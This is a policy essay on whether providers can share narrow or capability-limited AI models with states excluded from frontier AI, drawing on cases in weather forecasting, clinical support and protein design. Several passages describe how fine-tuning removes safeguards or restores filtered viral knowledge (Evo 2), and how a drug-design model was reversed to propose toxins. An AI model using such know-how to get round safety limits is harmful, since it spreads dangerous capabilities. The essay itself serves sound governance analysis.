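# Sharing Narrow or Capability-Limited AI Models with States Excluded from the Frontier

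## The proposal and the four premises it rests on

Sharing narrow or capability-limited AI models is a proposed policy towards states that lack full access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. An excluded state is one that has no share in building or controlling frontier models. States can be excluded in several ways. A group of governments might concentrate all frontier development in one joint project and leave out the rest of the world. A single government can restrict exports. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the United States did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, after someone found a way round their safeguards. A developer can also decline to sell.

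Providers could give excluded states a more limited AI model, as a middle course between sharing a frontier model and sharing nothing. This might be a model that forecasts monsoons, an earlier-generation general chatbot, or a strong general model with no knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The recipient would get better medicine and harvests, while the provider would keep its lead and avoid spreading the means to build weapons. Writers on AI governance have suggested versions of this since at least 2023, usually in a paragraph or a box within a larger proposal.

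### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted access

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this over a very large body of data. The model gains its abilities through this process rather than having them written in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

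Training produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Fine-tuning, as this further training is called, uses a comparatively small body of data and costs far less than the original training. An agriculture ministry might fine-tune a general model on its own crop manuals in a local language. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious.

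Under hosted access, the file stays on the provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and they receive only the answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user, or retire the model. The host loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

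Casper and colleagues describe two cases involving OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people download more than three million times a month. Even if OpenAI stopped supporting that model, existing copies would keep working. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them after publication.

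Almost all of this literature is about public release, where anybody can download the weights. Giving them to one government would be somewhat different. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties of downloadable models: broader access, greater scope for customisation, local use, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. A private transfer to a ministry removes only the first. A contract could forbid the ministry to copy or alter the weights, but the provider would have little means of noticing a breach, and a state has its own laboratories and secrecy laws. A leak would also make the weights public.

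### Limits in the model and limits in the service

Developers can make a model do less by limiting its subject, its level or its content.

A **limit on subject** produces a narrow model. The developer trains it for one domain, such as weather or protein structure, and it never acquires general abilities, like conversation or programming, that the developer would need to hide or remove. A narrow model can still have a wide range of uses within its domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, another biological model, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks. A model that predicts protein structure, for example, can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design new peptides. AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 are still narrow in the sense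 used here, since neither can draft a law or write software.

A **limit on level** leaves the model general but makes it weaker across the board. The provider shares either a smaller model, which it can make by distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), or an older one that its newer models have overtaken. Such a model will still take up any subject, including dangerous ones, but less well than a stronger model would. An older model keeps the abilities it had at release even after newer models overtake it, so if it was dangerous then, it is still dangerous now unless defences have improved.

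A model with a **limit on content** is strong in general but lacks particular knowledge or skills, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. One way to impose this limit is data filtering, in which the developer leaves material on the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The other is unlearning, in which the developer alters the model after training so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so it matters whether the developer acts before or after training.

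All of these limits are properties of the weights, so they travel with the file. Limits that the provider's service enforces do not, though a user may see no difference. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a clear example. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes them as the same underlying model. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, safeguards divert the query to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic offered it at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. The current versions keep this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity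 or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, and its limits come from diverting some queries. Anthropic can change this kind of limit after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because they caught too many harmless requests. It still barred dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A state that received the Fable 5.2 weights could run them without diverting any queries and would then have Mythos 5.2, so a provider that wants to hand over a limited model has to make one whose weights are themselves limited.

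### What the proposals offer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most centralised scheme. One highly secure international facility would hold a monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would ban all other training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The facility would start with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks. Its first outputs would be breakthroughs that extend AlphaFold's work, or medical advances such as a cure for cancer. It would check these for safety, then distribute them to all members. General-purpose systems would follow only if the facility judged its systems safe enough.

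It is unclear whether MAGIC would share narrow models or only their results. Hausenloy and colleagues justify equal distribution by pointing out that "this information" costs little or nothing to pass to one more country. That reasoning applies to scientific results, such as the structure of a drug, at least as well as to the model that found them. Sharing only results is safer because the recipient has no model weights to tamper with, but it also means the recipient cannot use the model to investigate its own questions. The beneficiaries are signatories, which have given up their own frontier development and may have no access to the facility's internal research. States that refuse to sign would face export controls on AI chips. Since the moratorium would still allow narrow systems for uses such as medical imaging and fraud detection, members could build some narrow models themselves, and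 sharing would be valuable only for what the facility could add to those.

A proposal addressed to the US government treats sharing as a bargaining tool and sets out nine choices about what to share and on what terms. Some concern the model: whether it is narrow or general, whether it is current or one to three generations old, and how far fine-tuning and filters restrict its answers. Others concern the terms of use: how closely the provider monitors the recipient, whether it can revoke access, and whether it slows the model down or caps the number of copies running at once. The rest concern resources and knowledge: what computing power to share, what data, algorithms or expertise to share, and how much to disclose about how the model was built. One practical reason to share narrow models is that general models are harder to evaluate before sharing.

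The levers rest on a distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power. Sharing power shifts the balance between provider and recipient, while sharing benefits leaves it roughly unchanged. Allowing unmonitored use of the best American model would count as sharing power. A limited model is meant to share only benefits, which also makes it a weaker bargaining chip, because a state asked to abandon its own frontier programme may want power in return. Providers also prefer access they can revoke, but recipients have good reason to value such access less. Handing over a model's weights is a more credible promise because nobody can take them back.

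Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) start from development policy in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They grant that security concerns may justify restricting the spread of general-purpose AI, but argue for deliberately widening access to applications that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in fields such as healthcare, education and agriculture. They suggest paying for these through prizes, advance commitments to buy, or a global fund like those that finance vaccines. A small precedent dates from 2023, when the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa. Dennis and colleagues count such applications among the options that are promising and low-risk enough to start at once.

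An application need not run on a narrow model, however. A tutoring program may be a thin layer over a general model on a company's servers, in which case the service is what limits the user, not the model. It may also run on a small model on a school's own computer. The GovAI report distinguishes access through applications, APIs and weights. Its case for development applications does not depend on which of these is used, but the difference matters a good deal for the proposal considered here.

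The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines the two aims by defining benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer together with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Transferring technology without spreading dangerous capabilities requires technology that lacks them. Limited models are an obvious candidate, although money and training for local engineers would serve some of the same ends.

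Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes the other way and offers outsiders restricted use of the strong model. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The note, which its author presents as work in progress, models the project on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation for satellite communications. A few allied countries would found it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. A non-member that agreed to stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and would receive four things:

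- cheap but restricted API access,
- the right to trade in AI-related and AI-generated products,
- a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty,
- a share of the project's equity.

Countries that did not agree would lose all AI-related trade. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the total equity, with half divided equally among them and half allocated by population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get under 0.03% from the equal half. The offer does not transfer any model weights. The provider relies on the controls available to a host, and offers money and promises in exchange for the recipient's restraint.

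Limited models are only one of the things a non-proliferation regime could offer, as two further proposals show. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear bargain, in which states accept safeguards and gain access to peaceful technology, but its main inducement is advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the scale of AI training for every country, including the United States and China, and let everyone keep using current safe applications. A universal cap mostly removes the question of what to give excluded states, because no state is allowed to go further than the others, but the question remains wherever some states keep building and others are not allowed to.

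### The argument

Put as plainly as possible, the case for sharing limited models is this:

1. **Useful.** A limited model gives an excluded state substantial benefits that it could not easily get in another way.
2. **Harmless.** Used as delivered, the model gives nobody a serious new capacity to do harm.
3. **Durable.** The limit survives once the recipient holds the weights.
4. **Acceptable.** Excluded states will take the model on the terms that come with it, and will not seek frontier capabilities by other means.

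If all four hold, a provider can share much of the good that AI does without spreading its dangers or starting a new race. But strengthening one premise can weaken another. The more a model can do in biology, the more useful it is to a vaccine institute and the harder it is to call harmless. A provider worried about durability can keep the weights under its own control, but that makes the offer less acceptable to a government that fears dependence.

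If the model is not useful, the offer is only a gesture, and the same money would do more elsewhere. Even an excellent model could fail to be useful. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho and colleagues, warns that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone", and that a body devoted to global benefit would also have to support education, infrastructure and local business. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Usefulness also depends on what a state can get if it refuses the offer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best downloadable models are only several months behind the closed frontier. A donated general model that is two generations old may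 therefore be worse than what the recipient can download for free.

If the model is useful but not harmless, the provider spreads a dangerous capability just by delivering the model, even if no one tampers with it. Hausenloy and colleagues reply, in effect, that systems below their threshold take supervised actions and remain largely controllable through human oversight. I do not think this reply applies to this case.

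Supervision may answer the worry about accidents, but in deliberate misuse the supervisor is the one who intends the harm. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not wish to dismiss misuse. Where the premise fails, the provider can offer hosted access instead, share results rather than models, or withhold only the models in that field. For example, it could withhold a dangerous protein-design model and still share one for flood forecasting.

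The risk from a limit that isn't durable depends greatly on the kind of limit. A narrow weather model has no hidden abilities for fine-tuning to restore. A recipient can improve a small general model, but bringing it up to the frontier would take much of the computing power and expertise that excluded states lack. Limits on content carry the most risk, because if fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge, the recipient has both a strong general model and the dangerous knowledge, the combination the provider set out to prevent. How the provider removes that knowledge therefore matters a good deal. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which filtering biohazard text out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training. Such resistance only raises the effort required, and a government can put in more effort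 than most.

Forethought's offer does not need the durability premise, because outsiders never hold the weights. But this arrangement makes the offer less acceptable to them, since a host can read a ministry's queries and switch the service off during a quarrel. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main hazards of benefit-sharing for this sort of reason.

Finally, excluded states might refuse. They might object to the second-class status of being formally allowed less than others under the same arrangement, or they might prefer free downloads or a programme of their own. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes how AI's benefits spread, and a state courted by both can hold out for better terms. How much a refusal matters depends on what the provider wanted. A scheme like Forethought's,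 which offers benefits in exchange for a promise to stop frontier training, fails if states refuse to make that promise. The development case that Dennis and colleagues make depends less on agreement. A model that helps a clinic read X-rays does so whether or not the government has promised anything in return, though the provider will have gained no restraint by sharing it.

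## Domain-specific models: what a recipient gains and what it goes without

Single-domain models seem the easiest way to meet the first premise, that a limited model is useful, because most of the proposals promise gains in farming, medicine and science. However, developers use "domain-specific" for three different kinds of system, and a recipient that holds the weights gets much more from some than from others.

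### Three senses of "domain-specific"

A model is narrow by construction if its developers trained it on one kind of data from the start. ESMC, a protein model, is one example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a neural network can learn from these strings much as a chatbot learns from sentences. According to Hugging Face's download page, *ESMC 6B*, the model learned from billions of protein sequences. It has six billion weights and cannot process English or programming languages.

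Other domain-specific models start as general models. Google made MedGemma by training its general model, Gemma, further on medical material, which improved its medical ability and left most of its other knowledge in place. OpenAI retrained more heavily to make GPT-4b micro, a model for protein engineering. In a passage quoted by readers discussing *Accelerating life sciences research*, the company explains that it started from a scaled-down GPT-4o, to use what that model already knew, and then trained it mostly on protein sequences. That much retraining may well reduce some general ability, but only as a side effect, and a provider would have to test for what remained.

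The term also covers general models merely instructed to stay on one subject. A company can write a page of instructions telling a chatbot to discuss only crops, have its software add that page before every question, and sell the result as a farming adviser. The limit disappears for anyone who holds the weights, as with Fable 5.2's safeguards.

The proposal needs models that are narrow by construction, and a general model tuned for one domain is not. A state that receives MedGemma receives Gemma's general abilities along with better medical ones. Sharing it may be safe, since Google already publishes Gemma's weights, but the safety would come from Gemma being fairly weak rather than from the medical tuning. A frontier model tuned for medicine would still have frontier capabilities in other areas.

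Tuning a model for one field can even make it more sensitive to share. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and offered it only to qualified customers. Yet it scored only slightly higher than the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis (75.1% against 73.2% on first attempts).

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

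The strongest case for narrow models comes from agriculture. Farmers who rely on rain have to decide when to sow, and those who sow after a first shower can lose their seed if the rains then stall. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* estimates that hundreds of millions of smallholders in the tropics depend on knowing when the rainy season will start.

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly solves physics equations for every cell. Olivia Graham of Google Research told Hudson, writing for the *Wall Street Journal*, that until very recently this took "a 100 million-dollar supercomputer". A machine-learned model trains on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. Forecasters feed each prediction back in to get the next. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that uses physics for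 the large movements of air and a neural network for processes too small for the grid. According to Supply Chain Digital's *Can Google's AI Forecasts Improve Supply Chains for Farmers?*, it runs on a single laptop.

India's agriculture ministry chose its forecast with help from a team led by the University of Chicago, which recruited researchers from two Indian institutes and from Berkeley. The team tested several models and found that NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) best predicted the monsoon. The team blended these two models with historical rainfall records from the India Meteorological Department.

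How the team tested the models mattered as much as the models themselves. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), the team's own paper, criticizes the usual tests for averaging a model's weather scores and ignoring what local people need to know. The researchers instead scored each model on a measure of monsoon onset relevant to planting. They used data the models had not trained on and checked both the predicted dates and the predicted probabilities. On this test, the AI models had skill at regional scale weeks in advance.

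In 2025 the government sent the resulting forecasts to 38 million farmers. The monsoon arrived early that year and then, according to the government figures in Hudson's article, stalled for 20 days. The forecasts predicted this pause, which is much harder to forecast than an average year.

There is strong evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but less evidence that they improve harvests. The figure of 38 million includes every farmer who was sent a forecast, whether or not they acted on it or earned more. The economist Michael Kremer's estimate that farmers could gain over $100 for each dollar spent is a projection. In *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, Kulkarni (2026) cites a World Bank finding that small farmers in that Indian state saved up to $560 by adapting to forecasts, but this maximum doesn't show what a typical farmer saved.

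A bigger difficulty for the proposal is that India did not need anyone to share these models with it. Google and the European centre publish NeuralGCM and AIFS under licences that let anyone use and adapt them, so even a state shut out of every frontier model can download both.

India contributed the rest of the system: long rainfall records, scientists able to test the models, and a ministry that could reach tens of millions of phones. It has since built on this. Outlook Business reports that the India Meteorological Department launched its own forecasts in May 2026, combining conventional models with AI. They come out every Wednesday, cover up to four weeks ahead for each block (a subdivision of a district), and have an error of about four days.

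A donor can still help countries that lack those things. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (September 2026) announced $60 million to bring forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million smallholders over three years, or about 60 cents per farmer. The money goes to six organisations, including two universities and a maize and wheat research centre, that work with governments to produce the forecasts and get them to farmers. Useful sharing in agriculture probably looks more like this than like the transfer of a model.

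### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on AI in ordinary clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, and it concerns a general model. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic record that clinicians fill in during a visit. At set points in the visit, the software sends patient information, without identifying details, to OpenAI's API (Thitu, 2025). A green, yellow or red alert then appears, depending on how serious the possible error is. The first study used GPT-4o. iAfrica reports that Penda adapted the model to Kenyan clinical guidelines.

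That study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), a summary by staff of Penda, OpenAI and Kenya's health ministry, reports that the researchers randomly assigned clinicians, in blocks, to have AI Consult or to work as usual. Independent physicians then rated the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Across all of Penda's clinics, the same reductions would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

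OpenAI was helping to evaluate its own product here, and an error that a reviewer finds in a record may not harm the patient. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

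Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Such failures are rare in primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Detecting modest effects on deaths or hospital stays might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

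The tool did improve the clinicians' work. Reviewers assessed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it. They also examined 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed that advice in only a fifth of those cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit would justify it.

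The Penda clinics also show why a set of narrow models can't easily replace a general one. Some 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or infection, 35% had respiratory problems, 28% had gastrointestinal problems and 13% had neurological or psychiatric ones, and many had several at once. A model that reads chest X-rays would help a few of these patients, but AI Consult had to handle whatever the clinician typed about any of them.

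Agweyu and colleagues contrast this with older rule-based software, which helped clinicians follow guidelines but had limited effect because its logic was rigid and it required too much data entry. A model needs a broad command of language to read free text about any complaint, and developers give it that command by training it on text about nearly every subject.

If a provider gave another country's clinics the same tool by handing over the weights, it would be giving them a general model that could also write software and answer questions on any other subject. Tuning the model for medicine first, as Google did with Gemma, would not change that. Penda avoids the problem by using hosted access, but its clinics then depend on OpenAI to keep the service running.

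### Specialised and general models in protein science

Until recently, science was the domain where narrow models had the clearest advantage. A common task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen spot on another protein, as a first step towards a drug. The designer first finds a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, then a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Software predicts which candidates are likely to work, and a laboratory makes and tests those. Biologists have separate specialised models for each computational step.

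On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could do much of this with reasoning and ordinary code. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed shapes for binders to five human proteins, and that a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 bound their targets, including 18 for one protein and only one for another.

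Specialised models still did important parts of the work. SolubleMPNN chose the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected the designs worth making. In a separate experiment, GPT models wrote new sequences for known structures, and 85% of the designs for one protein and 62% for another bound their targets. But binding alone does not make a design a medicine, and OpenAI published no figures on potency or toxicity.

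The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) sets the results beside those of RFdiffusion, a specialised model that designs protein shapes. Together with Faisal's figures, they give this comparison:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| New binders that bind in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised tools) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
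| Building a protein around a given structural feature (MotifBench) | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein (PoseBusters) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, where 1 is a perfect match | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The two laboratory figures come from separate campaigns, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The other rows are computer tests, and OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised some of the public structures in them. When it introduced GPT-4b micro, OpenAI also cautioned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in the real world. Even so, a general model not built for this work beats a specialised one at some tasks and is very poor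 at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence.

Anthropic's models have done this as well as OpenAI's. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that new versions of Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks did.

Specialised protein models are therefore still worth having for an excluded state, and they are easy to get. Anyone can download ESMC, and a well-funded state could train something similar. Going by the figures on its download page, training ESMC took about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for training outside their central facility. People who want to run or fine-tune the model on their own machines can use smaller versions.

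A laboratory with only domain-specific models still has to choose the right one, write the code to connect it to the next and interpret the output. A frontier model can do much of this work. In testing for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that an earlier OpenAI model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. That skill is also one reason people worry about misuse of biological models. In practice, a scientist in an excluded state who has the domain-specific models must find colleagues to do work that a scientist with frontier access can give to a frontier model.

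### What no set of narrow models supplies

A generous provider could keep adding models to the package for weather, crop disease, X-rays, proteins, materials and other fields, and each would be useful to somebody. But a large part of what people now use AI for doesn't belong to any one domain.

There is no narrow model of administration to offer in place of a general one, because administration consists of reading, writing and computing about whatever comes in. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes a general model that fills in forms, updates customer records, does research online, drafts documents and analyses scientific data. It also builds a website and checks that its features work, installs software, and resolves problems that it sees on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with its predecessor's 65.7%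 at about 75 minutes. A tax authority or a hospital's billing department could use it for many tasks.

Research often crosses fields in the same way. Choosing the monsoon forecast took meteorology, machine learning, social science and some knowledge of what a farmer can do with three weeks' notice. A weather model helps with one part of that work. Someone still has to ask whether its predictions are the ones farmers need, and a general model can at least help with that question.

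Cyber defence is harder to handle with a narrow model. Such a model might flag unusual traffic on a government network, but to find and repair a weakness in a program, a model has to understand the program, which could be almost anything. Astra is very good at this. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks.

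The company points out that the ability to find unknown weaknesses helps defenders patch them, but it also classes the model's cyber capability as "Critical" under its own safety framework. A cautious provider would therefore be especially keen to withhold the ability that would best protect an excluded state's ministries, and the state may meanwhile face attackers who have that ability.

Another consideration is adaptation to local languages and needs. Farmers in India can now get advice in their own languages on crops, pests, weather, markets and government support, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). These tools, which the Bank calls "small AI", run on basic smartphones. But a service that takes questions on all these subjects in ordinary speech needs a language model behind it. A forecasting model supplies only one of the facts that go into the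 answer.

Local needs also change. If a new pest appears or a ministry alters its subsidy rules, someone with a general model can describe the pest to it or give it the new rules. The provider of a set of narrow models has in effect chosen in advance which problems they can help with, so if none covers the new case, the recipient has to ask for another.

These gaps matter less because the recipient can largely fill them with freely downloadable general models. But those models then provide most of the benefit, and the narrow models add only modestly to it.

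### Whether better models are what poor countries lack

One could reply that this asks too much of the proposal. Many poor countries are short of electricity, trained staff and, as Dennis and colleagues stress, computing hardware and internet connections. A frontier model would help them little without these. Wiaterek and Snoeij think few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, and they also cite gaps in education and uncertain regulation as obstacles. The World Bank report that Kulkarni describes urges developing countries to adopt small, low-cost AI tools quickly. On this view, texting a good rain forecast to a farmer who has never used a chatbot is worth more than access to a system that drafts legislation.

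The Kenyan trial shows how little advice can do when the next step in care is missing. More than half of the adults assessed for diabetes risk counted as at risk, yet clinicians tested only 5 or 6% of them, with or without AI. A better model would not have changed that if the obstacle was the price of a test or a lack of time to do one.

*When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes something similar on Indian farms. In May 2026 the national weather service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala five days early. It came late, and June's rains were erratic. Smallholders had little irrigation and weak local advice about what to plant in the shorter season.

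But the reply also counts against narrow models. If electricity or staff are the bottleneck, a donated crop model will go unused just as a frontier model would, and the provider should spend its money on power lines and training instead. Narrow models have an advantage only where they avoid the bottleneck. The monsoon forecasts did, because one capable office could run the model and farmers needed only a phone, but few services work that way.

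A shortage of trained staff can also be a reason to want a general model. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of doctors in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached a health service, so poor care is a problem as well as lack of access. A clinical officer with no senior colleague to ask has more use for a second opinion than a hospital full of specialists. The trial could not show that the second opinion made patients healthier within two weeks, but the second opinion did improve diagnoses and treatment plans at a very low price, in clinics that already had electronic records and an internet connection.

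The reply also depends on excluded states being poor, and many would not be. If a few governments ran a joint frontier project, most of the states outside it would have some reliable power and some competent engineers, and several would be rich. They would lack little besides the frontier model. Their scientists already use the published weather and protein models, so a formal offer to share such models would give them almost nothing new.

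## When a narrow model is itself dangerous

A capable state can already use the published weather and protein models, so a provider would have to share restricted models to offer it something new. Developers restrict many of these for commercial reasons, but they restrict some because the models could help someone do serious harm. Such a model can be as narrow as one that forecasts monsoons.

A model's breadth is the range of tasks it can do, and its hazard is the harm someone could do with its output. The two are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together in general models, since a system that can help with almost anything can probably help with a weapon. Narrowing a model removes the hazards outside its domain but not those within it. For example, a model that only predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies is still dangerous.

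### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. Its software proposes molecules and predicts their properties, including toxicity, so that chemists can avoid the poisonous ones. For a Swiss conference on scientific trends that might threaten security, the company's researchers had the software seek toxic molecules instead. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) report in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* that the software could design thousands of potential weapons within hours, all at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

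*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the work. Urbina told Scientific American that "it wasn't any different from something we had done before" (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*). The main difficulty for a provider is that the software must recognise poisons to keep them out of medicines, so removing the dangerous knowledge would also spoil the product.

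However, the result was a set of predictions on a computer, which King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls a "computational proof". *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) dismisses the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough of them. This is a fair point about states in particular. A government that wants a nerve agent already knows of several, and its hard problems are making, storing and delivering them. The demonstration is a reason to be careful with drug-design models, but it does not show that sharing one amounts to sharing a weapon.

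### What the developers of Evo 2 left out

Developers of biological models have mostly tried to limit them by filtering their training data. Evo 2, a general biological model, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. It can estimate the effect of a mutation or write a new sequence.

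Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, because they wanted to publish the weights without spreading an ability to design human viruses. ESM3's developers did something similar for the downloadable version of their protein model, removing viral proteins and sequences on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins.

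The exclusion worked on the model as released. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance at certain tasks involving these viruses. When its developers tried to make it generate viral proteins, they judged the results "effectively random".

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether someone holding the weights could restore the ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on 110 human-infecting viruses. They then tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus, which it had never seen, escape immunity. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model did no better than guessing, while a public tool built for this task scored 0.8.

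Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the recovered ability carried over quickly to closely related species but poorly, or not at all, to more distant ones. Fine-tuning also raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in human viruses from 0.03 to 0.16. This is still low, though close to the correlation for a protein model trained without filtering out such viruses. Wei and colleagues consider Evo 2's abilities "not readily exploitable" for harm.

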